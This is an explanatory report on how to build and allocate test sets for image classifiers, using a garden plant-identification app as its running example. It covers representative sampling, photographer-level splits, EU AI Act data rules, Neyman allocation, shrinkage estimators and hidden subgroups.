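GeoDE, a set of photos of everyday objects from six world regions, shows how much a carefully made test set can differ from a sample of real use. Ramaswamy and colleagues commissioned the photos from more than 4,500 workers through Appen, which hires people online for small tasks. The photos cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

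Workers received the name of an object and took up to three new photos, each of a different example. The object had to be well lit, in focus and unobstructed, and to fill at least a quarter of the picture. Appen's staff checked every photo by hand. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of each object in each region. Within each region they concentrated on three or four countries, chosen partly because Appen already had workers there. The main African countries were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

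This design is good for comparing regions because the rules were the same everywhere, so differences in how people chose and framed their pictures should matter less than in web photos. Ramaswamy and colleagues also point out that people tend to upload exciting pictures and leave out mundane ones, a bias that commissioning avoids.

GeoDE's photos don't show how often a classifier would be right in everyday use in any of these regions. That depends partly on how often people use an app to identify each object, such as a wheelbarrow in Nigeria, which nobody knows and GeoDE wasn't designed to measure. The test is also probably easier than real use because the photos are clear. The instructions excluded darker lighting and partly hidden objects, which were among the factors that Gustafson and colleagues linked to CLIP's errors on photos from poorer homes.

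The choice of objects could have the opposite effect, because the researchers deliberately picked objects that were likely to look different around the world. The gaps they found between regions may therefore be larger than for a random selection of household objects, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

The collection method also affects the photos. A simple classifier could tell GeoDE photos from Dollar Street photos with 96.1% accuracy, although some of that may come from differences in which objects they show. In another experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers on each collection, using 13 kinds of object found in both. When they tested on Dollar Street photos, they needed 3,000 GeoDE training photos to match the accuracy they got from 250 Dollar Street photos. When they tested on GeoDE photos, even 4,788 Dollar Street training photos couldn't match 250 from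 GeoDE. A classifier trained on part of a collection therefore has a large advantage when tested on the rest.

### Keeping photographers and sites apart

A test set can match real use in every measured proportion and still be too easy if its photos come from the same people or sites as the training photos. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend deciding what will be new to the classifier in real use and keeping it out of the training data.

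| What will be new in use | What to keep apart |
| --- | --- |
| Visitors to the same garden | All photos by the same visitor |
| Gardens | All photos from the same garden |
| Patients at a hospital that supplied training images | All images of the same patient |
| Hospitals | All images from the same hospital |

The garden's classifier may train on glasshouse photos because it will be used in that glasshouse, but it must not train on photos by visitors whose pictures are in the test set. A company that wants to sell the app to other gardens needs test photos from gardens that aren't in the training data.

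Baygin and colleagues stress that repeating a badly designed test doesn't fix it. If every hospital's X-rays are in both the training and test sets, a hundred random splits will give very consistent results, but those results will only apply to hospitals in the training data. They also point out that a test set becomes part of development once a team uses it to choose between versions of a model. When the garden refreshes its data, it should assign each new visitor's photos permanently to either training or testing.

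In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared photographers can matter when testing models that guess where a photo was taken. In four of the five test collections they checked, 56% to 98% of the test photos came from photographers who also had photos in the data the models trained on or searched.

For a large collection of street photos, researchers made new training data that excluded photos by anyone whose work was in the test set. As a control, they removed the same number of training photos at random. The table shows the percentage of photos for which three methods named the right country.

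| Method | Random photos removed | Test photographers removed | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLONK, which generates a location | 73.2 | 46.6 | 26.6 |
| Copying the location of the most similar photo | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.2 |
| QuadTree, which picks an area of the map | 59.3 | 20.3 | 39.0 |

Removing random photos changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the smaller amount of training data can't explain the drops. Removing photographers also left some areas without any training photos, but PLONK still lost almost 25 points on test photos from areas that did have training photos. It also fell from first to fourth among the eleven methods compared, behind two general-purpose models that didn't use the collection's training data.

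In the street-photo collection, test photos were already kept at least 1 km from training photos, but that didn't separate the photographers. Even among test photos at least 100 km from any training photo, 87% came from a photographer with photos in the training data. Splitting photos by distance is therefore a poor substitute for splitting them by photographer.

The effect is probably smaller for a classifier that names objects. A photographer's identity is a strong clue to location, because people take many pictures in the same few regions, but a weaker clue to whether a picture shows a rose or an orchid. The Algiers tree-photography competition is better evidence for the garden. In that competition, classifiers trained on one team's photos lost 11 to 16 points on average when tested on other teams' photos.

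Strict separation can also make a test slightly harder than real use. For example, a fifth of future visitors might be members whose earlier photos are in the training data, and the classifier may be more accurate for them than for newcomers. The garden could report accuracy for returning visitors separately, but it is safer to use the accuracy for newcomers to decide whether the classifier passes.

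### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires representative test data for "high-risk" systems, which include some biometric systems and many medical devices but almost certainly not a flower app. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the amended text, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also take into account the geographical setting where the provider intends the system to be used, as far as that purpose requires. Providers must check the data for biases that could harm people and for gaps that prevent compliance.

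The article doesn't define "sufficiently representative" or specify a number of photos or sites. The duty to have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people concerned could support a dataset that mirrors the population in miniature, one that covers its variety, or both. A provider may also meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so no single one has to be representative. The article sets no minimum accuracy for each place, although testing by place would be an obvious way to look for biases and gaps.

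Recital 122, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, is more specific about location. According to the copy on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* page, authorities should presume that a provider complies with the relevant data-governance measure if it has trained and tested the system on data reflecting the geographical setting of use. On this wording, testing in the right place isn't enough for the presumption to apply if all the training data come from elsewhere.

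In medical imaging, one reason to include hospitals like those that will use the classifier is that convenient data often come from only a few places. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of US clinical studies in which 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients. They also quote a proposal by Kelly and colleagues that each healthcare provider assemble its own test set and use it to compare the available systems. A local test set would show how well a system works for that provider's patients, but a small clinic may struggle to collect enough images.

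These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so some classifiers may stay in use for years without meeting Article 10.

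The same regulation lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if other data aren't enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. This could help a tester tell whether a performance gap between hospitals comes from their equipment or their patients.

A draft European standard, prEN 18284, may eventually make "sufficiently representative" more precise. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* page, it defines metrics and methods for assessing how representative datasets are, including test data. Germany's standards body, DIN, says the project began in September 2024. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, as published in 2026.

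To save time, the European standards bodies decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if national members supported the draft. The bodies would then wait until the next version to address comments on the draft (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If prEN 18284 takes this route, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

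## How should a limited number of test photos be shared among the groups?

A tester should give each group about the same number of photos to get a verdict on every group, but give larger groups more if the only goal is a precise overall accuracy. Most testers want both, and can set a minimum for the small groups, share the remaining photos in proportion to use, and weight the results afterwards. In the garden example, this makes the overall figure only slightly less precise. Some groups will still have too few photos. Statistical methods can then use information from other groups to improve the estimates, but they tend to make a group with unusually low accuracy look ordinary.

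### Proportional or equal shares

Suppose the garden can label 600 photos. Its handhelds may store many thousands, so labelling limits the size of the test set. Under proportional allocation, each section's share of the test set equals its share of use, which gives 300 photos from the rose garden, 180 from the meadow, 90 from the woodland and 30 from the glasshouse.

With 30 photos, an accuracy of 0.70 will usually be detected, but a group with an accuracy of 0.95 would pass the strict rule (a lower confidence bound of at least 0.9) only 21% of the time (see the section on sample sizes). Raising that chance to 80% takes 179 photos. Only 5% of a proportional test set would come from the glasshouse, so the full set would need 179 / 0.05 = 3,580 photos to include that many.

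Except in very small populations, precision depends on how many items the tester samples and hardly at all on what fraction of the population they make up. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, a guide to checking maps made from satellite images. The glasshouse therefore needs as many photos as the rose garden to give an equally precise result, though it is smaller.

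Equal allocation gives each section 150 photos. A section with a true accuracy of 0.95 then passes 66% of the time. This is much better for the glasshouse, but if all four sections were at 0.95, they would all pass only 19% of the time, because there are too few photos however they are shared.

### Weighting the results

A test set with the same number of photos from each section has far too many from the glasshouse to represent real use, so the tester has to weight each section's accuracy by its share of use, w_g. The rose garden has ten times the glasshouse's share of use, so each rose garden photo counts ten times as much as a glasshouse photo.

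Photos keep these weights even if the tester later regroups them. For example, a tester who wants the accuracy for roses across the whole garden must still give rose photos from different sections their original weights. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) similarly says that the formulas must account for each item's chance of selection. If the tester accounts for this, a poor allocation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

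The loss of precision is easy to calculate. One photo's result is either right or wrong, so its variance is v_g = a_g(1 − a_g), where a_g is the section's true accuracy. If section g has n_g independent test photos, their average has variance v_g / n_g, and multiplying that average by w_g multiplies the variance by w_g². The sections' samples are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of overall accuracy = Σ w_g² × v_g / n_g.

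With proportional allocation, n_g = w_g × n, where n is the total number of photos, and the formula becomes Σ w_g v_g / n. For the garden's current classifier, this equals 0.0673 / n. With equal allocation among four sections, the formula becomes 4 × Σ w_g² v_g / n, which equals 0.0811 / n. The test set of 600 photos split equally among the sections therefore estimates overall accuracy as precisely as about 498 photos drawn proportionally.

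If every section had the same accuracy, 600 equally allocated photos would estimate overall accuracy only as precisely as 150 / Σ w_g² = 411 proportionally allocated photos. The actual loss is smaller because equal allocation gives more photos to the glasshouse, where the classifier's results vary most.

Equal allocation is much more wasteful when one group accounts for most of the use. Suppose one group has 81% of use and 19 others have 1% each, all with the same accuracy. If each group gets 30 of the 600 photos, the estimate of overall accuracy is only as precise as one from 46 photos shared in proportion to use.

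### The best allocation for overall accuracy

Neyman, the statistician behind stratified sampling, also worked out which allocation makes the overall estimate as precise as possible. Adding one photo to section g reduces the variance by about w_g² v_g / n_g². If an extra photo would help more in the woodland than in the rose garden, the tester should move one there. The allocation is best when no such move helps, which means that w_g² v_g / n_g² is the same in every section. It follows that

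n_g = n × w_g √v_g / Σ w_h √v_h,

where the sum runs over all sections.

For the garden, the products w_g √v_g are 0.109, 0.077, 0.045 and 0.023, which add up to 0.253. Neyman allocation therefore takes 258 photos from the rose garden, 181 from the meadow, 107 from the woodland and 54 from the glasshouse. The resulting variance is 0.253² / n, or 0.0642 / n, so these 600 photos give the same variance as about 629 photos allocated proportionally.

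That is a gain of only 5%, and it requires knowing each section's accuracy before the test. Neyman allocation also does little to help judge the classifier's performance in the glasshouse. It takes more photos from sections where the classifier makes more errors, but a section with a tiny share of use still gets very few. The formula assumes that every photo costs the same. If a glasshouse photo cost four times as much to label, the glasshouse would, by the same reasoning, get half as many photos relative to the other sections.

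### A minimum for the small groups

People who check satellite maps face the same conflict. They want to know both how accurate a map is overall and how often it is right about rare changes such as deforestation. Olofsson and colleagues recommend giving each rare class 50 to 100 sample points and sharing the rest among the other classes in proportion to their area.

Olofsson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forest map and 641 points. The map shows deforestation on 2% of the area and new forest on 1.5%, so proportional allocation would give these classes about 13 and 10 points. They compare minimums of 100, 75 and 50, settle on 75 for each rare class, and divide the other 491 points among the remaining classes in proportion to area. With purely proportional allocation, the standard error for the accuracy of the "deforestation" label would be two to four times as large as with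 the alternatives.

In the garden, the tester could take 100 photos from each of the two smaller sections and split the other 400 between the rose garden and the meadow in a 5 to 3 ratio. The table compares all four allocations. The margins use the current classifier's accuracies, while the last column assumes an improved classifier reaches 0.95 in the glasshouse.

| Allocation | Rose garden | Meadow | Woodland | Glasshouse | 95% margin for overall accuracy | Equivalent proportional photos | Chance that the improved glasshouse passes |
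| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 300 | 180 | 90 | 30 | ±2.1 points | 600 | 21% |
| Equal | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | ±2.3 points | 498 | 66% |
| Neyman | 258 | 181 | 107 | 54 | ±2.0 points | 629 | 24% |
| Minimum of 100 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 100 | ±2.1 points | 600 | 44% |

The compromise estimates overall accuracy as precisely as proportional allocation does and doubles the glasshouse's chance of passing. Equal allocation raises that chance further and widens the margin of error on overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. For a garden with four sections and a required minimum for each, equal allocation is probably the better choice. The compromise is more useful when there are many small groups or one very large one.

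The exact minimum matters because the number of errors allowed rises in steps. Three more glasshouse photos would raise the chance of passing from 44% to 59%.

The minimums used for maps are also too low for the strict rule. Tyukavina and colleagues consider 50 points per class a reasonable minimum, and 75 to 150 sufficient when accuracy within each class is the priority. These sample sizes are meant to give a reasonably precise estimate. With 50 photos and an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to describe a section. But a section with 50 photos and an accuracy of 0.95 would pass the strict rule only 28% of the time.

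When a test has several purposes, Tyukavina and colleagues suggest calculating the sample each one needs and taking the larger number in every group. Suppose the garden wants overall accuracy to within 2 points and 179 photos for each section's verdict. Overall accuracy requires about 646 photos shared proportionally, or 323, 194, 97 and 32 by section. Taking the larger numbers gives 323, 194, 179 and 179, a total of 875. That many may not be necessary, because 179 photos from every section, 716 in all, would already give an overall margin of 2.1 points.

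The guide also advises spending at least 30% of a mapping project's budget on checking accuracy. That figure may not apply to a flower app, but it shows that a serious test may involve a lot of labelling.

### Planning from a pilot

Neyman's formula requires each group's accuracy, which the tester doesn't know yet. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample from each group, calculating the allocation from the results, and then adding photos to any group whose pilot sample is smaller than its allocation.

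This can go badly wrong when the classifier makes no errors in the pilot. If the tester labels 20 rose garden photos and the classifier's true accuracy there is 0.95, it has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. The formula would then treat the rose garden as perfectly predictable and give it no photos.

Tyukavina and colleagues show the same problem with a survey of forest loss in Nepal. A pilot of 100 points found no loss in the core of the stable forest, so the formula allocated no points there. They recommend replacing the zero with a small rate, such as 0.0001 or 0.005. With a total of 1,366 points, a rate of 0.0001 gives the core forest 22 points, as they report, while 0.005 would give it about 142. Keeping a minimum number of photos for each group avoids relying on a guessed rate.

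A pilot can also bias the results if the tester reuses its photos in the final estimate. A section that scores too high in the pilot by chance gets few new photos, so much of the error remains, while a section that scores too low gets many new photos, which dilute the error. The estimated accuracies are therefore slightly too high on average. For a pass-or-fail decision near the floor, the tester should either use only photos drawn after the pilot or fix the number of photos for each section in advance.

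### Sorting photos by confidence

Sampling separately from each section hardly improves the overall estimate, because differences between sections explain only 4% of the variance in the classifier's accuracy. The variance of the estimated overall accuracy would be 0.0702 / n for a simple random sample from the whole garden and 0.0673 / n for proportional allocation.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) look for better strata, the groups a tester samples from separately. They use the classifier's confidence score, or a stronger model's, to predict how likely the classifier is to be right about each unlabelled photo. They then group photos with similar predictions into ten strata and draw a random sample from each.

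Suppose the garden's classifier is confident about 80% of photos and is right about 99% of those, but only 66% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 0.924, but the variance with proportional allocation falls to 0.0528 / n, so the tester needs 25% fewer photos than with simple random sampling. Neyman allocation would need 57% fewer, because it samples the doubtful photos more heavily.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on a wide range of image tasks with a CLIP model. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories, the best version needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling. On Stanford Cars it needed about a fifth as many. On Dmlab Frames, a set of computer-generated scenes, the confidence scores were much the same for right and wrong answers, and the method saved no labels.

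Proportional allocation never did worse than simple random sampling in these tests, but Neyman allocation sometimes did. In the garden example, if the classifier's scores imply that it is right on 99.99% of the confident photos and 50% of the others, Neyman allocation takes only 7% of the sample from the confident photos. Those photos contain more errors than the scores imply, so the variance is 36% higher than with simple random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that the classifier is right on about 80% of the photos with a predicted accuracy of 0.8.

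This method is designed to estimate overall accuracy precisely and doesn't provide a verdict for each group. A tester who sorts the whole garden's photos by confidence may still label only about 30 from the glasshouse. Sorting by confidence within each section would be more useful, although the strict rule's binomial tables would no longer apply. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that the predictions may be poor on data unlike the training data. Photos from a neglected place often differ from the training data.

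### Choosing photos as results come in

The tester could also use the results so far to decide which photos to label next. For group verdicts, the simplest way to do this is to stop labeling photos from sections that have clearly failed.

For example, the garden could begin with 30 photos from each section and fail any section with seven or more errors. The current glasshouse would fail 84% of the time. If it does, the tester could divide the remaining 480 photos among the other three sections, 160 each. Only these new photos should count towards a pass, to keep the chance of a false pass at 5%. A section with a true accuracy of 0.95 would then pass 72% of the time, compared with 66% if every section got 150 photos from the start. The improvement is small because there are only four sections. It could be much larger with many groups and several obvious failures.

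Researchers have developed more elaborate adaptive methods for outside auditors, who can send inputs to a company's model but can't look inside it. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) measure the largest difference between groups in how often a model gives a positive answer, such as approving a loan. Each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor sees only how the model's answers differ between them, which reveals less of the model than seeing every answer would.

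They compare this with two simpler approaches. In the first, the auditor samples people at random from each group and compares the average answers. The number of queries needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will tolerate. In the second, the auditor starts with a class of possible models, keeps those that agree with the answers so far, and next asks about a case on which the remaining models disagree. This can amount to copying the company's model.

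Ajarra and Basu's algorithm, ALeBi, builds on the idea of querying where candidates disagree, but applies it to differences between groups. They prove that, up to a constant factor, it needs at most

(D + log(4/δ)) / ε

queries, where δ is the allowed chance of failure and D measures how varied the group comparisons can be across the class of possible models. Halving the tolerated error doubles this number, whereas it quadruples the number for random sampling. However, D could be enormous for a large image classifier, in which case the guarantee would be of little practical use.

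The method also solves a different problem from the garden's. An auditor can count loan approvals without knowing who deserved a loan, so the model's answers are the scarce resource. The garden already has the classifier's answer for every stored photo but lacks the true species, which information about the classifier can't supply.

### Merging small groups

When a group has too few photos to support a conclusion, the easiest response is to merge it with another group. If the tester merges the glasshouse with another section, the choice of section determines whether the glasshouse's problem still shows in the results.

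| Merged group | Accuracy, weighted by use | Floor of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasshouse and woodland | 0.85 | Fail |
| Glasshouse and meadow | 0.897 | Fail |
| Glasshouse and rose garden | 0.927 | Pass |

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common habit of putting small groups into a catch-all category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. Merging groups is safer if the tester has a reason to expect similar accuracy on them, for instance because two glasshouses have the same light and plants.

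A tester can also merge groups when drawing the sample and still report results for each group. The figures for the small groups will be imprecise, but readers will be able to see them.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Several statistical methods make a less drastic compromise by pulling each group's result part of the way towards the average. The simplest formula for this is

estimate = B × group's own accuracy + (1 − B) × average accuracy

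B = τ² / (τ² + v / n),

where n is the number of photos from the group, v the variance of a single photo's result, and τ the standard deviation of true accuracy between groups. If groups differ a lot or the group has many photos, B is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the group's own result. Statisticians call this shrinkage. When the tester estimates τ and the average from the same data, the method is a form of empirical Bayes.

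Suppose the average accuracy is 0.924, v is 0.067 and τ is 0.03. The table shows what happens to a group with an observed accuracy of 0.70.

| Photos from the group | Weight on its own result | Shrunken estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 29% | 0.86 |
| 150 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 300 | 80% | 0.74 |

If the classifier gets three of a group's ten photos wrong, the group ends up almost exactly at the floor. This is reasonable if the groups' accuracies spread evenly around the average, because a result of 7 out of 10 is then probably bad luck. But one group at 0.70 among 59 others at 0.93 would produce the same τ, and the method would then make the one group that differs look ordinary.

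Herlihy and colleagues use more information than a single average. Their structured regression describes a group's accuracy as

baseline + effects of its attributes + effects of measured features + its own adjustment.

Attributes might be "glasshouse" or "cheap handheld", and a measured feature might be average brightness. The method chooses these effects by minimising

Σ (n_g / σ²) × (predicted − observed accuracy)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of all effects),

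where σ² is the estimated variance of a single result. Groups with more photos count more. The second term, a lasso penalty, removes effects that don't improve the fit enough. If λ is 0, every group keeps its raw result, and if λ is very large, all groups get the same estimate. To choose λ, the researchers repeatedly fit the model to nine tenths of the data and check it on the rest.

In a single garden with four sections, the other sections provide little information for estimating results in any one of them. A company that supplies the app to forty gardens could learn how glasshouses usually differ from open-air sections, how gardens differ from each other, and how much darkness matters. It could then make a sensible estimate for a glasshouse with only 20 photos. But if that glasshouse has an unusual problem, such as constant condensation on the lenses, only its own adjustment term can reflect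 it, and the penalty tends to remove that adjustment when there are few photos.

Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on hospital records of diabetes patients, using samples of 5,000 patients divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Eight groups had fewer than ten patients. The regression gave much more accurate estimates than the raw results, especially for groups of up to 25 patients. Simpler shrinkage methods did about equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from shrinkage itself. The regression's main advantages are that it can include measured features and provides confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

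Averaged over all groups, those intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, but they could still miss most of the time for one unusual group.

In the second test, on speech recognition, the systems made the most mistakes on recordings of Black men and the fewest on recordings of white women. Structured regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the middle, which made the gap between them look smaller. The effect was stronger when the researchers averaged the results for each of the 105 speakers instead of treating 4,282 audio clips as independent. For a tester looking for the worst-served group, estimates that are more accurate on average may therefore understate that group's error rate.

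### Using results from other customers

*SureMap*, by Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), extends this approach to several customers who use the same model. A garden with few glasshouse photos could use results from other gardens that have bought the app. Those gardens need to share only each group's average result, its number of photos, and an estimate of how much individual results vary.

The method assumes that a group's true error rate is the sum of a shared level, an effect for each attribute and an effect for the group itself. The usual size of these effects determines how strongly to shrink each result. The method sets these sizes using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates how far the shrunken figures are from the truth without needing separate test data. When there are several customers, the method also uses their results to estimate the value each group's figure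 should shrink towards.

Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They then estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the available data, their method, SureMap, typically halved the error of the estimates compared with each group's raw result. It did better in all but two of the 50 places. In tests on speech recognition, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on every task, and adding results from even one more customer helped.

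None of these tests used photos. They also measured the average error across groups, which can fall even if the estimate for the worst group gets worse. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards showing less disparity, so it could make a model look fairer than it is. They advise looking at confidence intervals as well as the estimates.

A shrunken estimate is useful for deciding where to collect more photos, or for describing groups that nobody will ever test properly. It shouldn't be used to pass an undecided group. If the garden's own 20 glasshouse photos can't show that the classifier reaches 0.9, that claim depends on data from other places and on the assumption that this place resembles them.

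### Predictions for unlabelled photos

The garden may have 30 labelled photos from the glasshouse and 2,000 unlabelled ones. The difference estimator, which Fogliato and colleagues also tested, uses both:

estimate = average predicted accuracy on all photos + average of (actual − predicted) on the labelled photos.

Suppose the classifier's confidence scores predict an accuracy of 0.92 on all the glasshouse photos. On the 30 labelled ones they predict 0.91, but only 21 answers are right, which is an accuracy of 0.70. The corrected estimate is 0.92 + (0.70 − 0.91) = 0.71. Without the correction, the tester would have reported 0.92 and passed a classifier that gets about three in ten photos wrong.

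The correction has to come from the same group. If confidence exceeds accuracy by only 2 points across the whole garden, a tester who applies that correction to the glasshouse gets 0.90, and the classifier passes again. Any method that assumes the same relationship between confidence and accuracy everywhere will overestimate accuracy in a place where the classifier is unusually overconfident.

Correcting the estimate with the group's own randomly chosen photos makes it unbiased even if the predictions are bad. Good predictions make it more precise. If they explain a quarter of the variance in the results, 30 labelled photos give about the same precision as 40 would without predictions, still far fewer than the 179 needed for a good chance of passing.

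In experiments by Fogliato and colleagues, uncalibrated predictions sometimes made the overall estimate much less precise than a simple average of the labelled results, while calibrated predictions never made it less precise. But they calibrated the predictions on a random half of each labelled dataset, and a tester with a small labelling budget doesn't have that many labels. Combining the difference estimator with strata based on the same predictions brought almost no further gain, since both use the same information.

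### Synthetic photos

A tester could instead use an image generator to make more glasshouse photos. Herlihy and colleagues mention synthetic test data as one way to evaluate small groups, citing van Breugel and colleagues (2023). The generator learns from real glasshouse photos and other images, then produces new glasshouse photos of a requested species.

With generated photos, the number of photos no longer reflects the amount of evidence. If the classifier gets 70% of 30 real photos right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 generated photos, the margin would appear to be less than 3 points, even if the generator had learned about this glasshouse from the same 30 photos. The generator may fill in the rest from clear, well-lit flower pictures on the web, which would remove the conditions that make the glasshouse difficult. It may also draw the wrong species,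 which would make the photo's label wrong.

Changing one feature of a real photo requires fewer assumptions. The tester could darken labelled woodland photos or add condensation to them, much as MLTE's garden example blurs sharp photos, and see which change causes errors. This can suggest why the classifier fails in the glasshouse and which real photos to collect next, but the altered photos shouldn't count towards the verdict on the glasshouse.

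## What can a group-by-group test miss?

A classifier can meet the minimum score in every group and still work badly for some people. Those people may be grouped with others who get good results, or may have stopped using the app before the test. A passing result also stops being reliable once the classifier or its users change. Better records and repeated tests with new photos solve much of this, but an error count doesn't measure how much harm the errors do.

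### Subgroups nobody recorded

Suppose the garden starts letting visitors use their own phones, and only a tenth of the photos in one section still come from the garden's loaned handhelds. The classifier gets 60% of the handheld photos right and about 95.6% of the others. The section's accuracy is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.956 = 0.92, so it passes, even though people who borrow a handheld get a wrong name for 40% of their photos.

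A group-by-group test can miss a subgroup with much lower accuracy. If a group has accuracy a, a subgroup that supplies a share q of its photos can have an accuracy as low as 1 − (1 − a) / q. For example, if a group's accuracy is 0.92, a subgroup that supplies a tenth of its photos could have an accuracy of 0.20. The classifier could be wrong on every photo from a subgroup that supplies 8% or less.

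Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They studied a chest X-ray model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so a model could do well by detecting the tube.

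The researchers measured the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Splitting the results by hospital wouldn't reveal this if every hospital had a similar mix of treated and untreated patients.

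Testers can list and label important subgroups in advance, but only the ones they think of. They can also look through the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also had a program cluster images by similarity. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, it barely separated the known subgroups.

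### Letting a program find the subgroups

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate clustering method in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. The method sorts images into 15 clusters using each image's CLIP features and the classifier's prediction for it. The tester needs correct labels only afterwards, to measure each cluster's accuracy.

The researchers first created subgroups by adding a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, more often to those of ill patients, so that the classifier would learn to rely on these marks. Splitting the test images by one known mark missed most of the accuracy gap, but the clusters revealed it. On unaltered chest X-rays, the method found clusters with less than 60% accuracy, while most were around 90%. On photos of skin lesions, it found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the classifier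 labeled with only 5% accuracy.

The results on real images are less alarming than they look, because the method groups images partly by the classifier's output. An accuracy of 5% on the skin cluster means the classifier labeled about 95% of the benign lesions there as malignant, so the cluster may simply be a collection of false positives.

The same problem affects the team's later paper, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across clusters of chest X-rays, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on records such as age and camera angle. But in the cluster with the lowest accuracy, the classifier reported an enlarged heart in nearly every image and was correct for 61% of them. Without that cluster, the range is 0.76 to 0.92, only slightly wider than the range for recorded groups.

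Some clusters were still informative. The second-worst cluster contained many pacemakers, which the classifier may have treated as a sign of an enlarged heart. Retraining it to do better on that cluster raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance. Other clusters had no obvious explanation. The paper suggests sending patients in a weak cluster to a specialist even when nobody knows what they have in common.

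People often misread what these programs find. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of photos and asked them to describe where a model was failing. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on a sample of photos that matched it. Of the 136 descriptions the researchers could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% with one clustering tool, 49% with another and 35% when the students saw random errors.

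The number of photos in a group that fitted a student's description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Johnson and colleagues think the tools pick out the errors from a larger set on which the model performs well. For example, a tool might show 20 misnamed white roses when the classifier correctly names hundreds of others. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which is about language models, therefore recommends keeping the search for weak subgroups separate from the test that confirms them.

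Clustering might also miss the garden's handheld devices. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation during training. Their features may therefore not separate devices that differ mainly in image noise, even if the noise causes errors.

The best solution for the garden is to have the app store the device type with each photo. If those records don't exist, a tester can try to reconstruct them. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to infer attributes such as image quality from medical images, then use a small set with known attributes to correct the estimates. Uncorrected estimates could mislead. Suppose a program recognises nine in ten handheld photos and nine in ten phone photos. In the garden's case, half of the photos it assigns to handhelds would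 come from phones. The apparent accuracy for handhelds would then be 0.78 instead of 0.60, assuming the program's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

### Good results for every trait but not for every combination

Even with complete records, a test that checks one trait at a time can miss a problem. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of all men, women, black people and white people, but no black women or white men. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. It can happen by accident, as with the four garden plots whose accuracies averaged 0.90 by row and by column.

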